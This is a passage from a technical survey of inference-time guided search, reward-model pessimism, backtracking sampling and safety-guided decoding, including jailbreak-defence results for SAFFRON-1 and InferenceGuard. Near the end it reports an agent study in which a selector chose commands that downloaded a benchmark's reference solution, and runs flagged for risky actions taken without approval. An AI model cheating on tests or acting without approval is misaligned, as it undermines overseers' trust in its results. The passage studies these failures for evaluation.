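Training the reward model itself to be pessimistic has also worked on one task. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model this way, then trained a summarisation model to maximise its score without the KL penalty that limits how far a model can move from its original distribution. The summaries moved far from that distribution but remained good, so pessimism about the reward was able to replace the penalty on this task.

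### Matching the strength to the spread of scores

A fixed amount of pessimism may be too much for one prompt and too little for another. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose setting it separately for each prompt, according to how the reward model's scores spread near their maximum. They describe the spread with a number κ:

share of answers scoring within u of the maximum ≈ u^(1/κ)

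Scores run from 0 to 1. With κ = 5, about 63% of answers score above 0.9. That share falls to 10% with κ = 1 and to one in ten billion with κ = 0.1. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a "heavy tail". Here the term means many answers near the top, rather than its usual sense of a few extreme ones.

They argue for pessimism when κ is large and optimism when it is small. When many answers score near the maximum, pushing harder towards the top gains little and makes the choice more sensitive to errors in the scores. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule spreads selection over mediocre answers and misses the few that stand out.

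To estimate κ, the method takes the K highest scores and averages log((1 − next score) / (1 − score)), where the next score is the one ranked K + 1. For a prompt with top scores of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80 followed by 0.60, the estimate is 1.69. For a second prompt with 0.55, 0.50 and 0.48 followed by 0.45, it is 0.12. A formula then converts κ into a selection rule between the exponential weights of soft best-of-N and weights that rise linearly with the score. The first prompt would get a rule close to the linear weights, and the second a rule about halfway between the two.

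Hsu and colleagues tested this with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH. The optimistic rules typically improved at first and then lost accuracy, while the pessimistic one stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided the optimistic rules' later decline. The same pattern appeared on a test of human preferences with a learned judge.

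The paper's version of the chi-squared rule may be too weak a baseline, though. Its printed formula weights each answer in proportion to its score and omits the threshold that InferenceTimePessimism calculates. With scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, this formula would return the best answer half the time at any setting, while the version with the threshold can be tuned to return it every time. If the experiments used the printed formula, the missing threshold could explain part of the early levelling-off.

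The argument for optimism also has a gap. Hsu and colleagues count a rise in the reward model's score as a gain, and they measure the reward model's error as an average over ordinary answers. Like the chi-squared penalty, κ cannot distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare mistake. Caution, by contrast, uses features of the answer as well as its score. The two methods could be combined, with κ setting how hard to select and the prediction error used to identify which high scores to doubt.

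### When every answer gets the lowest score

Pessimism can also leave the system with no basis for a choice. In an example from *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026), a learner uses labelled examples to work out which answers are good and which are bad. Every prompt has the same two possible answers, X and Y. On all prompts but one, X is good and Y may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, Y is good and X may be good or bad. The learner knows this pattern but not which prompt is the exception.

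Given a new prompt and both answers, a pessimistic learner gives each answer the lowest reward consistent with the evidence. X gets 0 because the prompt might be the exceptional one, and Y gets 0 because it might be an ordinary one. The learner therefore rejects both, although at least one is certainly good. Always choosing X on new prompts would fail on at most one prompt, but worst-case reasoning gives that single exception as much influence as all the ordinary prompts together.

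In another example, pessimism succeeds where a learned reward function fails. The answers have a known order, and if one is good, every earlier answer is good too. If a pool contains any good answer, its earliest answer must therefore be good, and the pessimistic rule picks that one. Whether pessimism works thus depends on what the plausible reward functions agree on.

Their general remedy is to train a model to pick the good answer from a pair containing one good and one bad answer. The system compares every candidate with every other and returns the one with the most wins. If the model judges every such pair correctly, each good answer beats all the bad ones, so no bad answer can win as often as a good one. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 28 for eight candidates to 2,016 for 64.

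The underlying flaw also affects ordinary scores. Suppose three critics disagree about how hard a problem is. They score one continuation at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and another at 0.65, 0.4 and 0.15. The standard deviation is 0.30 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With λ = 3, the lowered scores are −0.40 and −0.35, so the rule picks the second even though every critic scores the first higher. Applying the penalty to the *difference* between the two scores avoids this mistake, because the differences are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

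### Applying the rule at every step

Continuations of the same prefix share most of their text, so their shared errors are probably larger in stepwise search than among independent answers. This makes it even more useful to know the uncertainty in the differences between candidates' scores. An ensemble can estimate this uncertainty without extra computation because each member already scores every candidate. Caution can't, because it produces only a single prediction error for each candidate.

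The caution predictor would also need new training data. A predictor trained only on finished answers may rate every unfinished one as unusual, so the developer has to train it on prefixes and compare candidates at similar depths. Even then, it would lack some of the evidence that helped in best-of-N. For example, it can't use the presence of the right end marker until the last step, after the search has made most of its choices.

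A wrongly lowered score does more damage in a stepwise search than in best-of-N, where the other good answers in the pool remain available. If the search keeps only one prefix and the penalty makes it drop the only good continuation at 5% of steps, a good path has a 60% chance of surviving ten steps and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Keeping several prefixes reduces this risk, provided that some of them are uncertain ones.

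Pessimistic value iteration adds up the uncertainty penalties from every step, so a path with an uncertainty of 0.03 at each step loses 0.3 over ten steps and 0.6 over twenty. In reasoning, this would favour short solutions whether or not they are better. For a critic that predicts the final reward directly, it is enough to subtract the uncertainty of the current prefix's score. Subtracting the penalties of earlier steps as well could count the same uncertainty many times.

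A preference for familiar text also doesn't necessarily keep the output close to the base model's. By the best-of-N formula, choosing the most typical of eight continuations can produce a KL divergence of up to 1.2 nats per step, the same limit as for choosing the highest-scoring one. Over many steps, the text could become more uniform than what the base model usually writes.

Small candidate sets are a particular problem for Best-of-Tails. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and a search with eight continuations per step would base that estimate on the top three scores.

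The closest example of caution calibrated over a whole sequence comes from robot control. In *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, Sun and Cheng (2026) use a model that produces each action by removing noise over many steps. At every step, the model makes two predictions, one learned from all recorded actions and one from the best fifth. The system adds up the evidence for the second prediction and moves towards it only when the total is strong. A single threshold limits how often it does so wrongly over the whole sequence. With separate tests at each of ten steps, a 5% error rate per test could lead to at least one error in up to 40% of sequences. A developer could set λ similarly for text by running complete searches on held-out problems and measuring how often they end on an overrated answer.

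The evidence that lowering the scores of uncertain prefixes improves a language-model search is still mostly indirect. The caution and Best-of-Tails experiments choose among complete answers, as do those of Qiao and colleagues, and Song and colleagues' stepwise search never reduces a prefix's share because of high uncertainty. A direct test would compare a search on the average of several critics with a search on the lowered score, using the same critics and the same amount of computation. A third search should shuffle the uncertainties among candidates at the same depth, to check whether the benefit depends on penalizing the right candidates. The test should also include an audit of the discarded prefixes.

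The right λ also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected after the search. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's preference for caution to the assumption that a learned policy will be used without any later chance to correct it. A chat assistant that sends its only answer to a user is close to that situation. A theorem prover that can test an answer and try again loses little by following an uncertain continuation, so it can use a smaller λ.

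## Exploring and backtracking when finished answers can be checked

When a reliable final check is available, such as a proof checker, overrating a prefix wastes only computation, but underrating one may lead the search to abandon the only route to a correct answer. Pessimism about uncertain prefixes therefore usually does more harm than good, and they may be worth trying.

### When a doubtful prefix is worth a try

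Suppose a search has two prefixes, A and B, and each is either viable or a dead end. A has a 60% chance of being viable. B looks less like the critic's training data and has a 30% chance. A viable prefix leads to a correct answer in 20% of completions, and a dead end never does. A system that returns a single unchecked answer should complete A, because that answer has a 12% chance of being correct, compared with 6% for B.

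With a final check and 32 completions, running all of them from A finds a correct answer 60% of the time. Running 16 from each prefix finds one 70% of the time, because the last 16 completions from A add almost nothing. If A is a dead end, all of its completions fail. With only two completions, running both from A works more often (22%) than running one from each prefix (17%).

Exploring therefore helps only if the system has enough attempts and completions of the same prefix tend to fail together. If every completion of A had an independent 12% chance of success, 32 completions would include at least one correct answer 98% of the time, and there would be little reason to try B.

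### Group Thompson Sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, designed a search that spreads its attempts in this way. They wanted to fix the problem from their own audit, in which beam search fell behind repeated sampling as the number of solutions grew. Their critic is an ensemble of ten last layers on one shared network. At each reasoning step, the search chooses b partial solutions to keep:

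1. The base model extends the current partial solutions into a larger set of candidates.
2. The system draws one plausible scoring at random from the ensemble and applies it to every candidate.
3. It keeps the candidate that scores highest under that draw.
4. It repeats the draw until it has kept b different candidates.

This adapts Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options, which picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. If candidate A scores highest in 70% of the draws and B in the other 30%, B has a 30% chance of being picked first, even if its average score is well below A's. A candidate that scores just below A in every draw has no chance of being picked first.

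On GSM8K, the method reached a pass@16 of 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary guided search and 90.8% for repeated sampling without a critic. It nearly closed guided search's gap to repeated sampling, but a search that generates several candidates for each one it keeps also writes more text. With only one solution, the method did worse than ordinary guided search, 67.8% against 75.4%, because, as in the example with A and B, trying the less likely prefix uses up the only attempt.

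Yu and colleagues also tried adding the uncertainty to the average score and keeping the candidates with the highest totals. This did worse than ignoring uncertainty. A likely reason is that the bonus applies to all b places, so it can fill them all with strange text, whereas random draws still give most places to candidates that usually score well.

They state that the method did not help on MATH, the harder set. On unfamiliar problems, the ten last layers may well agree on the same wrong score, so every draw would pick the same candidates. It is also unclear whether the gain on GSM8K came from the uncertainty estimates. In the team's earlier audit, a random draw that depended only weakly on the scores also kept viable candidates more often than strict ranking did. A comparison with random noise of the same size, unrelated to the ensemble's disagreement, would show how much the estimates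 contribute.

Another attempt to explore where the critic is unsure gave a negative result. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* trains a separate model to predict where the critic's scores are unreliable, then generates more continuations from those prefixes. The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data. But when used in search with instruction-tuned base models, the method only matched beam search, and with reasoning models its results got worse as compute increased. The paper concludes that the distribution shift that makes the critic unreliable also makes the uncertainty model unreliable. Song and colleagues got better results using dropout, which estimates uncertainty from the critic itself instead of a second trained model, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the better results to that choice.

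### Keeping discarded prefixes within reach

A search can also recover from underestimates without an uncertainty estimate, by keeping old prefixes. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Frontier* that beam search builds each new set of candidates only from the prefixes it has just extended, so a prefix dropped because of one bad score is never revisited. Their method instead keeps every prefix in a pool, which grows by a fixed number per round. It stores old prefixes as plain text and recomputes the language model's internal state when it returns to one.

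Storing older prefixes changes little if the search always expands the four highest-scoring prefixes in the pool. Those four stay in the pool after they are expanded, and every older prefix scores no higher than they do, so the search never goes back further than the prefixes it has just expanded. Tran and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random part of the pool and expanding the best prefixes within it. The size of that part depends on the critic's average score, so an average of 0.5 means drawing half the pool. If the search then expands only the best prefix in that half, it expands the prefix ranked third overall in about one round in eight, because the draw has to include that prefix and leave out the two above it.

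Keeping discarded prefixes available raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.3% in one comparison and from 51.6% to 54.7% in another. The system picks its final answer by score rather than by an exact check, so it may have found correct answers that it did not return.

### VGB, a walk that can go backwards

Returning to an old prefix raises the question of how often to do it. Rohatgi and colleagues answer it with VGB, an algorithm that adds one rule to ordinary token-by-token sampling. VGB treats all possible texts as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished answers are the leaves. From any prefix, the system either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

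adding a token: base(token | prefix) × score(prefix + token)

deleting the last token: score(prefix)

The score estimates W, the quantity from the exact sampling rule. When the target is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers, W is the chance of success. The system can't delete a token at the root or add one to a finished answer. In the version the proofs cover, it also pauses on a random half of its steps, which doesn't change where it spends its time in the long run.

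Suppose that answers have two binary tokens, the base model picks each with equal probability, and every answer except 11 is correct. The target gives a third of its probability to each of 00, 01 and 10. The true chance of success is 1 after a 0 and 0.5 after a 1, but the critic gives 0.25 and 1. A final check scores finished answers correctly. Ignoring pauses, the system moves as follows:

| Current text | Score | Delete a token | Add a token |
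|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | 20% to 0, 80% to 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 40% to 00, 40% to 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 33% to 10 |
| 00, 01 or 10 | 1 | 100% | – |

Ordinary sampling never deletes text, so the 80% of runs that begin with 1 all return 10, which should be returned only a third of the time. VGB also moves to 1 too often, but two-thirds of the time it immediately deletes the 1. In the long run, it spends one-eleventh of its steps at each of the three correct answers and the rest at unfinished text. If the system stops the walk at a random late step and uses the result only if it is a finished answer, the three answers are equally likely.

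### Why the errors cancel

If we multiply each weight by the base model's probability of the text the walk is leaving, the weight for adding a token to a prefix and the weight for deleting it both become base(extension) × score(extension), where the extension is the prefix plus that token. Each link in the tree therefore has the same weight in both directions. In such a walk, the share of time spent at any text is proportional to the total weight of its links.

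A finished answer has only one link, with weight base(answer) × score(answer). If the score of the finished answer is exact, this is the answer's weight in the target distribution, and it doesn't depend on the scores of unfinished prefixes. An inflated score for a prefix makes the walk more likely to move there, but also more likely to delete the last token once there, and the two effects balance. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to language models that fill in blanks in any order, and keeps the exact distribution over finished answers.

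The critic still determines how long this takes. If it gives a good prefix a score of zero, the walk never enters that branch.

### Two guarantees

In *Theorem 4.1*, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the final reward is exact and that every prefix's score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. For answers of H tokens, the walk then comes as close to the target as the developer likes in about

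H² × (1 + ε)⁴

steps, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The walk may end on unfinished text, so the system may have to repeat it a number of times that grows with H, which brings the total to about H³. A variant that pauses longer at finished answers reduces this to H². The theorem covers both the critic that was 10% too high after an a and the critic that was one token late, since neither was ever wrong by more than a factor of two.

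The running time is much shorter than the exponential time that drawing complete answers can take, but it is still long. If the scores are wrong by up to a factor of two, (1 + ε)⁴ is 16, and with a factor of ten it is 10,000. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, H² alone is a million, and each step requires scores for many possible next tokens. Treating each block of 50 tokens as a single step reduces H to 20, but finding a good block by sampling then takes more attempts, because the ratio of target probability to sampling probability can be far larger for a whole block than for a single token.

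*Theorem 4.2* requires that, at every length, the average of score divided by true value and the average of true value divided by score are both at most 1 + ε. The final reward need not be exact, and individual errors need not be bounded. The averages are taken over prefixes from the target distribution, so a test on base-model text cannot confirm that they meet this limit. The number of steps rises to about H⁵ × (1 + ε)⁶ / δ⁴, and the guarantee is weaker. Except for answers that together make up at most a share δ of the target's probability, VGB's probability of producing each answer is at most a factor of 48 × H × (1 + ε)² / δ below the target's.

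For 32 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 61,000, which is large for so short an answer. But it grows only in proportion to length, whereas good answers became exponentially rarer with length in the constructions where search failed. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if an exact check is available for choosing among the results, a number of VGB samples roughly proportional to H is enough to nearly match the target's expected reward.

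The paper's appendix also suggests a simple precaution against scores that are far too low. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and no prefix's score is wrong by more than 0.05. A good prefix could still have a score near zero, which would break the condition on ratios. If the developer adds 0.05 to every score, the condition holds with ε = 1. This is the opposite of a pessimistic penalty, and it ensures that the walk sometimes enters every branch. It works only if the largest error is small compared with the base model's success rate, so it helps least on the hardest problems.

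### Brackets and Python tests

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. For the main one, they trained a language model from scratch on strings of 32 correctly nested brackets, most of them square. They then gave it a prefix of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time, and trained a critic on 10,000 of its completions. The critic also scored the finished strings, so no method had an exact check. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method. A step is one move for VGB or one candidate token for best-of-8. VGB with momentum is a variant that changes direction less often.

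| Method | Valid strings | Different valid strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-of-8 at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB combined high accuracy with variety, while best-of-8 kept producing almost the same few strings. But the table also shows that backtracking isn't always worth the extra steps. A developer who has a bracket checker and wants one valid string could run token-by-token sampling and start again after each failure, which would take about 29 steps on average, compared with 393 for VGB.

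A further test used the exact check at the last position and compared where each method placed its opening brackets with where they should be, for 12 beginnings. VGB was closer to the target than token-by-token sampling for all 12, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. Drawing complete answers from the base model until one passes would give exactly the right distribution, and VGB took only about a third fewer steps than this method, averaging 416 compared with 604.

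In the other language-model task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote one-line tests of at most 32 tokens for a Python function that adds an item to a list. An exact check ensured that every returned test was valid, so the comparison was again about variety. VGB brought the spread of list lengths closer to the target, with an error of 70 compared with 92, though the standard errors were 8 and 7. About 37% of the tests were distinct with both methods.

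VGB lost its accuracy advantage on the Python task when the critic's input was only the language model's features for the latest token, instead of their average over all generated tokens. Such a critic's score may stop reflecting an early mistake as more tokens are generated, and then nothing causes the walk to backtrack. In the bracket task, by contrast, the average score fell soon after a mistake, often many tokens before the end.

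Backtracking helps most when each answer has many places to go wrong and the critic detects each mistake soon after it happens. In the task with blocks of four or five bits, once the critic had learned to evaluate completed blocks, VGB found correct answers faster than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew as the answers got longer.

All these experiments stopped the walk at the first finished answer, although the proof requires it to continue. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut can bias the output. In the two-token example, stopping early returns 10 in 62.5% of cases, which is better than the 80% from ordinary sampling but still well above the correct rate of one third.

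### How far back to go, and how many paths to follow

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies searches that can return to any earlier prefix, and shows that VGB is a special case. It proves that a search given the exact average number of steps remaining from each prefix never has to undo more than its latest step. The search generates extensions of its best prefix until one is closer to the goal, then continues from that one and discards the rest. Going back further is therefore a precaution against errors in the estimates.

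On the Game of 24, a version of their algorithm solved 81% of the puzzles using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts, a well-known tree search method. The 81% counts the better of two runs. Their theory allows for noisy estimates if the search can average out the noise by repeating them. They also show that even small errors can rule out an efficient search if they are fixed and unfavourable. A learned critic usually gives the same partial answer the same score every time, so its errors are fixed. This does not contradict VGB's guarantee, which concerns estimates of success rather than of remaining steps.

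VGB makes its moves one after another, so extra processors do little to speed up a single walk. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a parallel alternative, Sequential Monte Carlo, in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*. It extends N partial answers at once and, after every step, copies those whose scores rose and drops those whose scores fell. They prove a guarantee at least as strong as VGB's, with a waiting time that grows in proportion to H instead of H². But this guarantee can require a very large N. For 32 tokens, an exact critic and a target that at most doubles any token's probability, their bound requires about 200,000 partial answers to get within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the target.

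In practice, 32 were enough to beat best-of-32 on most MATH-500 problems. But accuracy was not higher with critics closer to the true values, and was often lower. Golowich and colleagues conclude that theories about sampling from the right distribution may not explain success on such problems. This caution also applies to VGB.

### When the final check can be wrong

How much exploring helps depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose a set of unit tests accepts all correct programs and 1% of wrong ones. If one in ten of the programs the search produces is correct, 92% of the accepted programs are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, that share falls to 9%. So when correct answers are rare, which is when exploring is most attractive, most of the answers that pass an imperfect check can be wrong.

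Replacing the check with a learned reward model is riskier still, because exploration produces the unusual answers that the model is most likely to misjudge. VGB does not correct these misjudgments, because only errors on unfinished text cancel. If the reward model in the two-token example accepted 11, VGB would return it a quarter of the time, however long it ran. Rohatgi and colleagues state that convergence to the target is impossible without exact final rewards, although errors on unfinished text still do not build up as they do in ordinary sampling.

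A developer in this position can still explore during the search and be cautious only when choosing among the finished answers. That choice can use tuned best-of-N, a pessimistic rule, or people who judge the few best answers.

### When a step cannot be undone

The argument for VGB relies on the fact that deleting a token restores the earlier prefix exactly. It no longer holds when an agent's command has erased a file, because deleting the command from the transcript does not restore the file. The agent's next steps then start from a situation that the shortened transcript does not describe.

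Azarmehr and colleagues show that a search can take exponentially more attempts when it cannot backtrack. If each of n steps succeeds half the time and any failure leads to a dead end, the search needs about 2n attempts with backtracking and on the order of 2^n without it, as in the earlier example of twenty coin tosses. An agent that acts in the world may not be able to start again at all.

Many actions can be made reversible. A coding agent can work in a copy of the file system, save the state before each command so that it can return to it, and change the real files only after the tests pass. Inside the copy, a command that the critic overrates wastes only computation, so the agent can try doubtful ones. The tests must also cover side effects, because a program can pass every test of its output even if the agent has deleted something else important.

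An agent can't undo a sent message, a payment or an experiment on physical equipment by restoring a saved copy. It can still search over plans before it acts, but it has only the critic's estimate or a simulation to judge how a plan would turn out. When it carries out the plan, it is like a chat assistant with one answer to give, and an estimate that errs low is the safer guide. A single system may therefore need to give a bonus to uncertain steps that it can undo and a penalty to those that it can't.

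## Testing whether guided search makes a model's outputs safer

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. Harm is harder to measure because no program can reliably decide whether an answer is harmful, severe failures may be too rare to appear in a small test, and a system can get a good safety score by refusing everything. The few studies of guided decoding for safety rely on learned models to judge harm, sometimes the same models that guided the decoding.

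### SAFFRON-1

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) use search to defend a chat model against jailbreaks. They first tried ordinary search on Llama 3 8B, with the small safety classifier Llama Guard 3 1B as the critic. With a compute budget of about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, roughly 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search. They attribute the weak defense to the compute used by the critic, which has to score every candidate at every step. The classifier may also judge fragments less accurately than whole responses, and the test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

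Their own critic scores every possible next token at once, like the faster critic of Rashid and colleagues, so it needs only one call per prefix. To train it, they ran Llama Guard on every prefix of the conversations in HH-RLHF, a public dataset, producing four million scores. The critic is trained to predict the score only for the token that came next in the conversation, so it gets no labels for the alternatives. At each step, the search considers the base model's most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 80%, and keeps the N extensions that the critic scores highest.

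Some tokens, such as many non-English ones, never appear in the training conversations. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never adjusts one part of the score for these tokens, and they exclude them from the search. This support constraint excludes only tokens that appear nowhere in the data, so it still allows a common word such as "however" after a prefix unlike any in the critic's training data. The conversations also did not come from the model that the critic steers. The paper does not test the search without the constraint, so the constraint's effect is unknown. It may be small, because the 80% limit probably removes most of these tokens anyway.

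The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts. Answers had at most 32 tokens, and every defence used about as much computation as best-of-32.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Widening the search lowered the attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 82.7% at a width of one to 55.8% at eight and 33.6% at 64. SAFFRON-1 needed 60 trillion operations to bring the rate down to about 40%, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative.

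These results are encouraging, but Qiu and colleagues do not name the model that judged whether an attack succeeded. If it was Llama Guard, its mistakes would not show up in the results. An answer can also turn harmful after its first 32 tokens. The examples of helpful answers all respond to harmful prompts, so they do not show whether the search makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

### What InferenceGuard guarantees

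Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for their system, InferenceGuard, in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. A cost model assigns a harm cost to the text as it grows, and an answer counts as safe if its total cost stays within a fixed budget. The system adds the remaining budget to the state so the critic can account for the harm cost already accumulated.

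The proof of safety assigns an infinite penalty to every answer that exceeds the budget. Any policy with a positive probability of writing such an answer then has an infinite expected cost. So if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely."

This guarantee applies only to an exactly optimal policy, whereas InferenceGuard searches with a learned critic, a network trained on five base-model answers per prompt. One output of the critic estimates the probability that the finished answer will stay within the budget, and the search accepts any block of text for which this estimate is above 0.5. Even with a perfectly calibrated critic, the search would therefore accept a prefix with a 45% chance of ending over the budget. The proof also treats the cost model as the definition of safety, so it does not cover harm that the cost model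 fails to recognise.

When every candidate fails, the search tries again and avoids repeating the failed candidates' tokens at the same positions. This adds variety but also pushes the search towards less probable text, where the critic is likely to have less training data. If the last retry also fails, the published algorithm continues with the candidates it has because it includes no fallback refusal.

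In the experiments, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The same cost model helped train the critic, guided the search and graded the answers, so these results show that the search can satisfy that cost model, but not how often people would find the answers harmful. Even by the cost model's standard, a perfect score on a finite test doesn't guarantee that future answers will stay within the budget. If Ji and colleagues ran all 3,400 test prompts, finding no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 1,100.

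Their comparison also shows why a safety rate should be reported with a measure of helpfulness. With an added penalty for harm, ARGS often stayed within the budget by writing very short answers, which received low rewards.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate reward and cost models, but it limits the expected cost instead of the cost of each answer. A system can meet such a limit even if a few of its answers are very harmful, as long as the rest have low costs.

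### When more candidates make a filtered system less safe

A common design discards the candidates that a safety filter rejects and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can fail. A filter that is wrong on only 1% of answers can provide almost no protection. Suppose that 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and that the reward model scores them higher than any safe answer. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99%.

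One experiment tested whether choosing among more answers makes outputs safer by sampling 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark judged the top-ranked answers. When at least one answer passed the filter, the share of top-ranked answers judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, Skywork, and the same candidates, filter and judge, the share fell to 6.8%.

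The system can select an unsafe answer either because no safe answer passed the filter or because the unsafe one outscored every safe answer that did. Having no safe answer to choose from becomes rarer with more candidates, and with 256 it accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe-answer rate under both reward models. Unsafe answers outscoring safe ones accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. Whether more search made the system safer therefore depended on how the reward model ranked the answers.

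The researchers also applied a chi-squared penalty, like that of InferenceTimePessimism, to the answers that passed the filter. The penalty limits how much selection can increase the share of unsafe answers, but it cannot identify which answers are unsafe. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice among the accepted answers. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7% with the penalty and 6.8% with plain selection, because the penalty weakened a ranking that was favouring safe answers.

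In these experiments, selection happens once, among complete answers. Wachi and colleagues suggest that stepwise search could amplify the filter's errors more, because it repeatedly steers the text towards high scores, but they did not test this.

### Independent judges

The evidence is more convincing when several unrelated judges agree. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026), a separate value module steers the language model's output. On 100 HarmBench prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 63–67% to 20–21%, as judged by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama Guard 2. Chance could shift the lower figures by about eight points, too little to explain a fall of more than 40. The agreement makes it unlikely that the module merely exploited one judge's errors, although all three judges might miss the same kinds of harm.

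A system's own score can also rise while an outside judge's ratings of its answers fall. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested ARGS at increasing reward strength. The average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. Tightly capping the reward for each token prevented this. The test measured general quality, so it does not show whether the answers became more harmful.

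Papers with "alignment" in the title do not always measure harm. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guides a large model with tree search, using the difference between a small model before and after alignment training as the critic. The method improved summaries, the sentiment of generated text and instruction following, but none of these tasks tests safety.

### Agents guided by a stronger model

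An agent can do harm at any step, before anyone sees its final answer. In Bhandari and colleagues' terminal experiments, a weaker model proposed commands, and either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose which one to run. The selector read the task, the history and the candidates, but not the weaker model's private reasoning. Only the chosen command ran, so the method does not need a copy of the computer for each candidate.

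The benefit of more candidate commands depended on which model chose among them. When Qwen3.6 proposed eight commands instead of four, the success rate rose from 53% to 58% with Kimi-K3 choosing, but stayed at about 52% with DeepSeek choosing.

Guidance increased token use from about 50,000 output tokens per attempt with Qwen3.6 alone to about 408,000 when Kimi-K3 chose among eight candidates. The researchers did not compare this with unguided agents given the same total budget. In public evaluations with different agent software, Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of these tasks by itself, so a developer who can have it read every step might do better to let it do the work. Guidance makes more sense if the developer has a reason to keep the weaker model in charge, but it isn't clear how it would help when the model to be steered is already the strongest one available.

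In the study, a language model checked runs on 36 tasks for risky actions taken without approval. It flagged 10% of Qwen3.6's unguided runs and about 3% of its guided runs. For K2-Horizon, it flagged 3% of unguided runs and about 4% of guided runs. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each model had only 36 unguided runs, so 10% is about four runs. The model that checked the runs was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it may miss the same risks as that selector.

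The same judge looked for cheating in all 2,300 successful attempts. It found four cases among 430 unguided attempts (0.9%) and 13 among 1,870 guided ones (0.7%). In one guided case, where the task was ambiguous, the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's online repository, then others that downloaded it and read the reference solution. The selector's instructions specified "correct, genuine progress" but did not mention permission or side effects. The check covered only successful attempts, so it would miss any damage an agent did before failing.

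### Does a general selector escape the training-data problem?

A general-purpose selector does not depend on a fixed set of base-model prefixes, so search cannot take it outside such a set. It also improved results on states that agents reached after many guided steps, which is good evidence that a broadly trained model can judge some situations unlike those in a small critic's training data.

The selector's judgement still comes from training data, which the developer usually cannot inspect. A developer using a small critic can compare a visited prefix with the training prefixes and add new ones where the critic fails, but has to find a general model's gaps by testing. A systematic preference also affects every turn. The selectors' preference for commands that change or run something helped on this benchmark, but it could be dangerous where the agent should inspect a file before changing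 it.

The problem has therefore mostly moved to the selector. Bhandari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landesberg, which found that a judge with good overall scores may still be poor at ranking candidates from the same state. The evaluator should therefore test the selector on sets of candidates from the agent's own runs, including sets in which the fastest option breaks a rule. One advantage of a general model is that the developer can instruct it to reject such options, but the experiments did not test this.

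### A protocol for evaluators

1. Collect held-out prompts that include harmful, borderline and ordinary requests. Choose judges that did not train or guide the critic, and have people grade a random sample as well as the answers on which the judges disagree.
2. Raise the search effort in steps, for example from one candidate to two, four, eight and so on, to at least twice the level planned for deployment. Keep everything else fixed and run each prompt several times.
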